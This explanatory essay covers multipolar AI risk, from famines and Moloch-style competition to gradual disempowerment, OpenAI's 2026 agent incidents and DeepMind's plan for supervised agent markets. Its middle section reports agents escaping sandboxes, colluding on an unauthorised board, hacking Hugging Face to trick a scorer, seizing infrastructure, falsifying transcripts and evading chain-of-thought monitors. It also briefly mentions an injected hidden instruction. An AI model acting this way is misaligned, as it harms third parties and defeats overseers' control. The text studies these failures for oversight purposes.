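Higher food prices can kill people, a far more serious harm than the few euros that higher petrol prices cost drivers. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the roughly three million people who died in the Bengal famine of 1943 starved mainly because they could not afford food. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised some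 people's incomes and the price of rice, but rural labourers' wages fell far behind. Traders who expected even higher prices held on to their stocks, which could contribute to the famine even if none of them wanted anyone to starve.

Bengal was hardly a free market, though. The British colonial authorities had removed rice and boats from coastal districts to keep them from Japanese forces in case Japan invaded. They prioritized feeding Calcutta, where many people worked for the war effort, and London sent much less grain than officials in India requested.

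Sen's account is also disputed. Peter Bowbrick and Mark Tauger argued that his harvest figures were unreliable and that food was much scarcer than he thought. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda also believes the shortage was real and blames the authorities for putting the war ahead of relief. Even in a severe shortage, people's incomes would have strongly affected who went hungry.

China's famine of 1959–61 happened under central command and killed far more people, nearly 30 million by the estimate Sen used. Local officials were under pressure to meet targets, so they exaggerated their harvests greatly, and the state took grain from villages based on these reports. Sen wrote that at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it actually had. He thought a free press and opposition parties would have exposed the truth sooner. In Bengal, a Calcutta newspaper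 had eventually published photographs of the dying and pushed the authorities to act.

In Bengal, the market supplied grain to people with money, and the hungry had none. China's government had the power to move grain to the hungry, but its officials had misinformed it about where the grain was.

### Companies that trade with one another

The people who could not afford rice in Bengal were competing with other people. In "Ascended Economy?" (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy where the competitors are companies with no people in them.

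Alexander began with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, and a parent buys one of the cars to take a child to football practice. Then the company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Each change makes it more profitable. Later, automated banks replace human investors, and the batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing after the last human had left it. He stressed that he was speculating.

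Such an economy could keep running without human customers because companies can buy from each other. A mining company could sell metal to a robot manufacturer and buy robots with the money. The scenario is harder to reconcile with human ownership. If people own the companies and banks, they can take the profits and spend them on things people want. The economy would stop serving people entirely only if they lost their property or their control over how it is used.

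The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how people might lose control in "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021). In his main story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that it gradually replaces the managers, including chief executives. Companies that keep people in these jobs fall behind because they are slower and more expensive. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until mining, construction, energy and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

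At first people benefit from cheap goods, and governments find the companies hard to understand and regulate. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland. Yudkowsky had feared a race between powerful agents to seize resources, but the companies Critch describes could do most of their damage through ordinary trade.

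Critch emphasised that stopping any single company would make little difference, because another would take over its role. An overseer would have to change the conditions that make the role profitable.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that the story also requires the AI systems to fail their individual owners. If each owner had an AI assistant that understood the danger and served them faithfully, it would warn them long before they lost control and could help them negotiate with other owners. This is a serious objection, since few shareholders would accept extinction. But an owner who understood the danger might still be unable to avoid it alone, and the negotiations would have to include nearly every important competitor.

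### Why responsible companies might lose

Alexander illustrated that difficulty in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) with 1,000 fish farms on a lake. Without pollution, each farm makes $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste reduces every farm's income by $1 a month. If all of them pollute, they all make nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each makes $700.

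A farm that switches off its filter saves $300 and loses $1 from its own pollution, so it gains $299, while every other farm loses $1. The gain is the same however many others have already switched off theirs, so farms that think only of their own profit will all stop filtering and earn nothing. A farmer who cares about the lake and keeps the filter after all the others have stopped will lose $299 a month and may go out of business first.

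Alexander argued that competition can destroy anything people value, because whenever giving up a value brings a competitive advantage, those who still hold it must give it up too or disappear. Companies that spend money on human interests could face the same choice once they no longer need human workers.

The process could be slow. Suppose half of all capital belongs to companies that spend some of their profits on people and grow by 8% a year, and the other half belongs to companies that reinvest everything and grow by 10%. After 100 years the first group would own about 14% of the capital, and after 200 years about 2.5%.

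The first group would still have grown more than 2,000-fold in the first century. This supports Hanson's view that a tiny fraction of a vast economy could be plenty for humans. But people need some things whose supply grows slowly or not at all, such as land, and richer buyers can bid up the price of those things. Bengal's labourers went hungry because their wages didn't keep up with the price of rice, and people in an automated economy might likewise be able to afford less of what they need most.

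A law can change which choice is most profitable. If the fish farms faced a fine of $400 a month for switching off a filter, each would make more money by keeping it on. The regulator would need to know which farms were polluting and be able to collect the fine from all of them. Automated companies might avoid such a law by moving to a country without it, much as share orders moved to other exchanges in the Flash Crash. They might also pay for political campaigns against it.

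The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued in a talk on competition and values that competition may reward cooperation. Humans evolved under fierce competition and still developed trust, friendship and a sense of fairness, partly because these helped them work together. AIs that deal with one another repeatedly might also do better if they were honest and kept their promises.

This makes it less likely that competition would destroy everything of value. It is less reassuring about what would happen to humans, because AIs might cooperate only with those who could offer something in return. Humans have often been kind and fair within their own groups while treating outsiders and animals badly.

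### How people could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, tries to explain why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People influence them partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, but institutions also depend on human work. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and a government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army. Workers and soldiers can also refuse to cooperate.

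If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would lose one of their main reasons to look after people. This could happen even if no AI sought power or deceived anyone. Each company or ministry could replace people for sensible reasons, and competitors that refused would fall behind.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others. As wages fell, people's spending would matter less to companies. Companies that earned most of the money could use it to influence laws. AI systems that produced most of the news and entertainment could change what people wanted and considered normal, so voters might even support changes that weakened them further.

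Owners would have more protection than workers. People who live on income from shares don't need jobs, and governments could give every citizen a share in automated companies. But Millidge argued in "Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment" (2025) that property would be weak protection if AIs made all the important decisions about it. Owners who could not understand what their companies were doing would have to rely on other AIs to explain it. They would also need courts and police to enforce their rights, and those institutions might depend on AIs too.

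Voters would keep their legal rights at first, and a majority without jobs would have a strong reason to vote for higher taxes on automated companies. It is less certain that governments would obey them. Some states that live on oil revenue have remained undemocratic partly because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and is still a strong one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong may survive such a change.

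Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much the economy and government still depend on people, to detect a decline early. These measurements would not show exactly when to act. Falling wages, for example, might mean that people were losing power, or that they needed to work less because they had other income. But waiting for certainty could make it harder to respond, because workers can use strikes and taxpayers can put pressure on a government only while employers and governments still need them.

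## OpenAI's agents and models in 2026

The automated companies in those scenarios belong to many owners, and nobody can direct them all. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is evidence about the opposite arrangement, in which one company trains and runs the models, controls the computers they run on and keeps the records. In July, about 700 of its agents attacked another company during a test, and OpenAI took a week to find out. In September it began releasing a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, then shelved the next version because of problems in its own tests.

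None of these systems is a singleton, because OpenAI has strong competitors, governments can restrict it, and it was able to switch its agents off. Its experience therefore provides little evidence about an AI that could prevent people from intervening. It is more useful for judging how well one owner can oversee thousands of instances that it can still stop.

### The July attack

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to see the models' full abilities. It relied on isolated environments to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

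Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the most advanced model it offered to the public. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gave these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from the test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy private code and data |
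| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was and reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but had not connected them with the attack. The companies made the connection within a day of comparing their findings.

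OpenAI might have traced the attack without hearing from Hugging Face, since its own alert started the investigation and its staff found material from Hugging Face among the agents' files, but Hugging Face noticed the attack first. If OpenAI had also owned Hugging Face's systems, it would have had more of the evidence from the start, but there might have been no separate security team to notice what OpenAI's had missed.

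### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test and decided that they did not need to stop it.
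- On 4 July, the agents were so active that an internal service crashed. Staff discovered the next day that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The repair had fixed particular weaknesses, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for a way around them.

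The leaders who handled the July crash did not understand that the agents' messages to one another mattered, although another team had seen some of them in May. Because OpenAI owned the whole system, it had the right to combine these observations, but it had no reliable procedure for doing so. Firms in a market can also fail to share what they know, but they may have legal or commercial reasons to keep it secret.

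Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who ignored their warnings, OpenAI's staff investigated the June alarm and correctly identified where the activity came from, but they misjudged how serious it was.

Automated monitors might have helped. Current language models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI used other AI systems to check this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour during much of its training and most of its internal programming work, but not in these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. By late August, however, its researchers knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and the same monitors might do less well against something unfamiliar.

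OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In June the tests continued because staff saw no need to stop them, but the new rule makes pausing the default. This is closer to the Chicago exchange's automatic pause, which worked before anyone knew why prices were falling. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic.

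### A group that nobody had planned

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board that one agent had set up, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

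The agents divided up the work and developed rules for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

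OpenAI had not given the agents a common goal, but many of them faced tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and at least some were probably impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Because the agents shared a model and a reason to misbehave, the attack is a fairly clear case of correlated failure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one of the investigators estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

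Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI teaches its models to work in teams when they are given a tool for it, and believes this taught them to look for other ways to collaborate. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. Each new copy of the model would have started with the same habit.

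OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get it to accept cheating. They already knew how to produce the hidden codes, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents attacked another company because of this mistake and gained nothing.

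Some agents read the messages, decided that the attack was wrong and left. Others objected to particular tactics, and a few destroyed data to stop other agents from passing on private information. One agent hesitated because it recognised that OpenAI had not authorised it to harm a real company, but it continued after another agent wrote "GO" on the board, treating that message as if it were permission from a person.

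The agents that objected did not prevent the attack, even though many of them presumably ran on the same model as the attackers and had similar abilities. This is relevant to the hope that a minority of aligned AIs could protect people from the rest. We can't tell how large a minority the objectors were. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but many may have finished their runs before it began.

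The group was also far from unified. Agents got in one another's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause. Although the agents had one owner and ran on only two models, the overseers faced a loose group whose members came and went, and had no plan for dealing with it.

### Stopping the agents and working out what happened

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could act without asking anyone's permission. On 20 July it blocked the test throughout the company and cut most of the agents' network connections. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of research models, and two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack. Although OpenAI owned every copy, it had missed one version from the same family, which it found still running on 29 July.

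Agents also attacked the systems that OpenAI used to run them, and on 19 July they gained full administrative control of part of its research infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI recovered it by removing the agents' access and rebuilding the affected systems. A more capable group of agents might have used such access to make itself harder to stop. That possibility is a serious problem for the argument that a single system gives people one convenient place to intervene.

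OpenAI could delete an agent's copy of Hugging Face's data, but it could not undo the exposure of that data. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to Centrum.cz's account of a later lawsuit in *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

OpenAI also paused training of new models for two weeks to improve its safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but nobody had the authority to decide for both companies whether to pause.

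In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it has since blocked. The pause ended on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So two months after the attack, OpenAI still had weaknesses of the kind that had let agents escape in July, even though safety was a priority and it had full authority over its systems.

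OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face about six weeks after it happened, whereas the official explanation of the Flash Crash took almost five months. The accounts came sooner because OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

METR's investigators received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, far too much for people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. They found that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they saw were only tests and easy to notice, but an overseer could not count on that in future.

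OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were all outside the agreed scope, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Investigators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be tactful, and METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

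### A model whose reasoning is harder to monitor

On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that had no part in the July attack. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its tasks. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

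But OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's longer safety document calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

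OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. A model that can deceive its monitors on request may not do so unprompted. The researchers also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, so they think the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The two findings are hard to combine, however, because a model that is harder to monitor may be flagged less often for that reason alone. Suppose the older model did something seriously wrong in 100 tasks and the monitors noticed 80 of them. If the newer model did so in 60 tasks and the monitors noticed 40, flags would fall by half, but 20 cases would go unnoticed both times. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including separate tests of its behaviour. But as monitoring gets weaker, that conclusion depends more on tests that the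 model might recognise as tests.

The chain of thought was also one of the main sources for understanding the July attack. Without it, investigators would have seen 700 agents breaking into Hugging Face but would have had much more trouble finding out that the agents were trying to fool a scorer. OpenAI says it wants to keep this kind of monitoring useful and that it also needs other methods.

Some experts worried more about what other companies would do. Astra reportedly uses a more efficient design that could, if developers took it further, make a model's reasoning impossible for people to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, warned that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might (Fortune, 2026). He wanted OpenAI to lead the way to an industry-wide standard. A company with no competitors could keep its models' reasoning readable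 even if that made them less efficient, whereas a company in a race has to worry that a rival will accept the less readable design and overtake it. But having no competitors would not make a company choose the readable design, and OpenAI was not obliged to choose it either.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it said it had dropped the plan because the model had not met its safety standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It did not always tell users accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

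The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Persistence had been one of the causes of the July attack, when agents kept looking for a way to complete tasks that may have been impossible. Customers want an agent that does not give up easily, but it may be hard to train one that also stops when it should.

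The decision is some evidence that a company's internal checks can work despite commercial pressure. OpenAI tested the model against its own standard and accepted an unwelcome result, even though it had competitors and its annual developer conference was the next day.

But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a more valuable product. OpenAI's managers could have released the model anyway without approval from any outside body.

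A required check before release also comes too late for some dangers. It would not have covered the research model behind the July attack, which OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI now requires models in Astra's class to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. But that evaluation still comes after at least some of the training, and in May OpenAI's agents were communicating without permission during training.

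In September the gate was working, but it was still voluntary. It would protect people as long as OpenAI wanted it to and had chosen the right tests. That may be enough for a product with many alternatives, but it would be a weak safeguard for the only powerful AI in the world, whose owner would have nobody else's standards to compare with its own.

### Incidents found late, and other owners

There were other incidents like the July attack, and OpenAI was not always the first to disclose them. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then started a regular system for disclosing incidents and reported six more on 17 September.

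On 16 October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). The long review shows the value of having one owner with complete records, since OpenAI could search them for incidents that nobody had noticed, but it also shows how much the company had missed at the time.

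Fixing one fault in a model may create another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to someone who should not have received it, though it never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in 2026. Even when the faults are similar, each company has to find and fix them separately, and one may repeat a mistake that another has already understood. Some fixes do spread. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in a widely used data-compression tool and reported it, so everyone who installs the new version is safer. But a better way of training or monitoring agents spreads only if the company that develops it publishes the details and its competitors adopt them.

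A single owner would need to make each correction only once. But with several owners, staff at one company may notice a problem that staff at another have missed, although they can usually examine a competitor's models only from the outside.

Independent researchers can inspect a company's AI systems if the company lets them. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. In November, OpenAI announced a wider programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training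 periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or commercial secrets.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knew of the dangers and did not isolate its experimental systems properly. The suit mentions at least 80 incidents and asks the court to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests its models. OpenAI denies that it has systematically neglected safety, and objects that the suit singles out one company for risks that every major developer faces. If California wins, the court's orders will bind OpenAI whether or not it agrees with them, but not Anthropic, Meta or Google.

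## A plan for supervised markets of AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rules for every AI agent in a market, regardless of who owns it. Their plan is more like regulating a stock exchange than testing a product. Much of it does not exist yet, and they present it as a research agenda.

### General ability from limited agents

Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. If one developer built such a system, the developer could test it before release. But they argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can do together what none of them can do alone.

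In their example, one agent takes on the job of producing a financial report and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue, a fourth runs code to find trends, and the first combines the results. A network that could handle enough different jobs this way would have general ability even though each agent was limited.

Overseers might not notice when this happened. A developer chooses when to release a model, but a network can become more capable whenever someone adds an agent or a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems their members can't, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Humans might also be part of the patchwork, if agents set the goals and hired people for narrow jobs.

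The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that teams with central checking did much better than single agents at financial analysis, but no better on average across all their tasks. Single models have also improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could manage only software tasks that take people less than three hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Mythos Preview as able to complete, about half the time, tasks that take people at least 16 hours. The first AGI could therefore be a single model. Much of the plan would still be useful, because several such models might trade with one another.

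### Dispersed knowledge

Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect many agents, based on scarcity and dispersed knowledge. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that no central planner could collect all the facts an economy depends on, because each person knows only some of them. Prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers far away use less of it without needing to know why.

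Tomašev and colleagues describe a market in which the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. If answering a customer's question costs 20 cents with a leading model and 1 cent with a specialised agent, a company with a million questions a month would pay $200,000 for the model or $10,000 for the agent, and might accept slightly worse answers for the lower price. This demand could support many specialised agents.

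Hayek's point is a better argument for many agents than for many owners. A thousand copies of one model could each work with a different customer and use what that customer knows, even if the copies were identical and one firm owned them all. An AI company could also gather far more information in one place than a planner could in 1945, though people may not know what they are willing to give up for something until they have to pay for it.

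### Rules, records and overseers

The market would operate inside a sandbox, which separates agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. A fully closed sandbox would be safest, but agents that couldn't affect anything outside would have little economic value. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a partly closed one, where agents get outside data through approved channels and people check actions such as payments before they take effect. They admit that every channel is a possible escape route, and that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking their actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to keep them off it.

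Inside the sandbox, the rules would make harmful behaviour expensive. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers who can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones will choose the cheaper ones. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. Agents would also pay for harm they cause others. For example, an agent that added text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text repeated what was already there, because the repetition makes searches worse for everyone. A tiny tax on each interaction could discourage agents from flooding one another with offers.

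Circuit breakers, like trading halts in finance, would respond to sudden jumps in activity by first slowing particular agents and, if necessary, pausing all nonessential activity. Other limits would apply to any group of agents that rapidly gained computing power or created new agents.

Each agent would have a permanent identity, tied to its owner's legal identity and listed in a central directory. It would also register a role, such as data analyst, and have access only to the tools and information that role required. An agent's reputation would depend on its past behaviour, and the market would quickly exclude agents that broke others' trust. For important jobs, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

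The bond has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a seller can gain $5,000 by cheating, keeps the money even if caught, and has a 50% chance of losing its bond, the bond has to be more than $10,000.

Agents would be able to add entries to the audit ledger, but nobody would be able to remove them. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would make the later codes wrong. This protects entries after they are written but doesn't ensure that they were true to begin with.

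Several independent bodies of trained people would have the authority to investigate and intervene. They would need AI monitors, since agents may trade far faster than people can follow. The exact thresholds for intervention would stay secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Outside the market, laws would assign liability for harm that a group of agents caused together, much as a company can be liable for what its employees do. Insurers would charge more for risky agents, and regulators would stop any agent or owner from gaining too much power.

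Tomašev and colleagues think that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate transactions they can see instead of having to align a thought process they can't. But the plan requires every agent to be aligned, to resist manipulation and to let authorised people stop it. It therefore involves most of the work of making a single AI safe, as well as the work of running a market.

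The plan also depends on the safeguards failing at different times, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. The safeguards would be more likely to miss the same faults if the monitors, the AI overseers and the agents all ran on the same model.

### One purchase, step by step

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a company whose agent negotiates with suppliers' agents to buy server hardware. A manager authorises the agent to spend $20,000, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Suppose the price is $15,000 and the market has every safeguard in the DeepMind plan.

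Before the agents can trade, the market checks who owns them and whether they have the right certificates. This would stop an impostor that nobody could trace, but it wouldn't reveal the manager's mistake, because the company did authorise $20,000.

The buyer's agent then reads the suppliers' listings. One listing might contain hidden instructions for any AI reading it to ignore cheaper offers. A filter would catch many such instructions, but probably not an ordinary exaggeration about how fast the servers are.

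Next, the agent looks at the supplier's reputation. A supplier could not easily praise itself under fifty false names, because the market would trace all fifty to the same owner. But a supplier that had filled forty small orders honestly and planned to cheat on its first large one would look trustworthy, and only a large enough bond would deter it. If every supplier's agent had learned to keep prices high, each agent's record could still look normal.

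The agents record the deal in a smart contract, a program that releases payment when certain conditions are met. The program will block the purchase if it checks the company's spending limit just before the deal becomes binding, but not if it relies on the limit the agent saw at the start.

A person who had to approve the payment might also notice. But if the company's agents made 1,000 purchases a day and each took two minutes to review, the work would take more than 33 hours a day, and tired reviewers might approve most purchases without much thought. A circuit breaker would not help, since a $15,000 order for servers is not unusual.

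When the servers arrive, an AI judge decides whether the supplier has kept the contract. It can compare the model numbers on the invoice with the order, but it can't open the boxes. The two agents may also have understood a word such as "delivery" differently, one as the day the servers left the warehouse and the other as the day they arrived.

Afterwards, the ledger should show that the manager lowered the limit before the agents closed the deal. That record would make it easy to establish that the buyer's own system had failed and the supplier had done nothing wrong, but it would not cancel the purchase. Reid and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation before a deal and allowing a cooling-off period after it, which would give the manager time to withdraw.

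### Experiments with buying and selling agents

Nobody has tested the whole plan, but several groups of researchers have let AI agents trade in simulated markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built mostly by researchers at Microsoft. Assistant agents bought things for invented customers, and service agents sold them for invented businesses, including Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

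In one example, a customer wanted a restaurant that served agua fresca and empanadas and had free parking. The customer's assistant searched for restaurants, asked their agents about parking and menus, and placed an order. Assistants did not know beforehand which businesses could meet a request or what they would charge, and businesses did not know customers' budgets. The agents could take only five actions, all through a central system: search, send a message, propose an order, pay and check for new messages.

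The leading models could get customers nearly the best possible results, but only when the search worked ideally. They did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality.

If real assistants behaved this way, restaurants would have a reason to spend money on faster agents instead of better food. No agent would be breaking a rule, so identity checks, ledgers and bonds wouldn't prevent it. The market's operator might be able to fix it by collecting proposals for a minute and showing them all at once. Bansal and colleagues designed their market to let researchers add features such as refunds and reviews, so others could use it to test changes like this.

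Experiments also suggest that a market's rules matter a great deal. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 agents in markets where sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need, as car mechanics often do. When the agents traded only once and sellers had no liability, sellers regularly offered deals on which buyers could expect to lose, and the market broke down. Over repeated rounds, sellers lowered their prices and buyers returned. But single sellers attracted the vast majority of customers, and the markets became more concentrated than those with human players. A market that starts with many sellers may therefore end up depending on one.

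In a double auction, buyers and sellers announce prices until they find someone to trade with. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language-model agents in these auctions were worse than humans at settling on the price at which supply equals demand. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared free negotiation with formal rules for pairing up agents, and concluded that market failure cannot be prevented without such rules. The results were closer to what the designers intended when no agent could gain by misstating its preferences. Some rules may have been too complicated for the agents to follow.

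These findings support the DeepMind plan's emphasis on careful market design, but simulations can make a safeguard look better than it is. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examines protective rules that appeared to help a lot, though much of the effect depended on the software connecting the models to the market. In tests with scripted sellers, the rules made people better off overall only if sellers had a particular way of destroying value. Otherwise the rules might only move money from one side to the other, or even leave people worse off.

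How researchers define success also matters. *BazaarBench* (2026), a test for agents that trade on behalf of consumers, distinguishes sales that the platform records as complete from sales that also respected the safety constraints. The $15,000 server purchase would meet only the first standard.

### When agents belong to several organisations

Bansal and colleagues controlled every agent in their market. Reid and colleagues explain why control becomes harder when nobody does. They distinguish three arrangements:

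| Arrangement | Who sets common rules | Why agents can trust each other | Who can correct problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It knows where every agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform | The agreement or platform vouches for members | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared body for dealings between them |
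| Open environment | Nobody, though some may adopt voluntary standards | They can check some claims, but often have no good reason to trust | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary groups for some shared problems |

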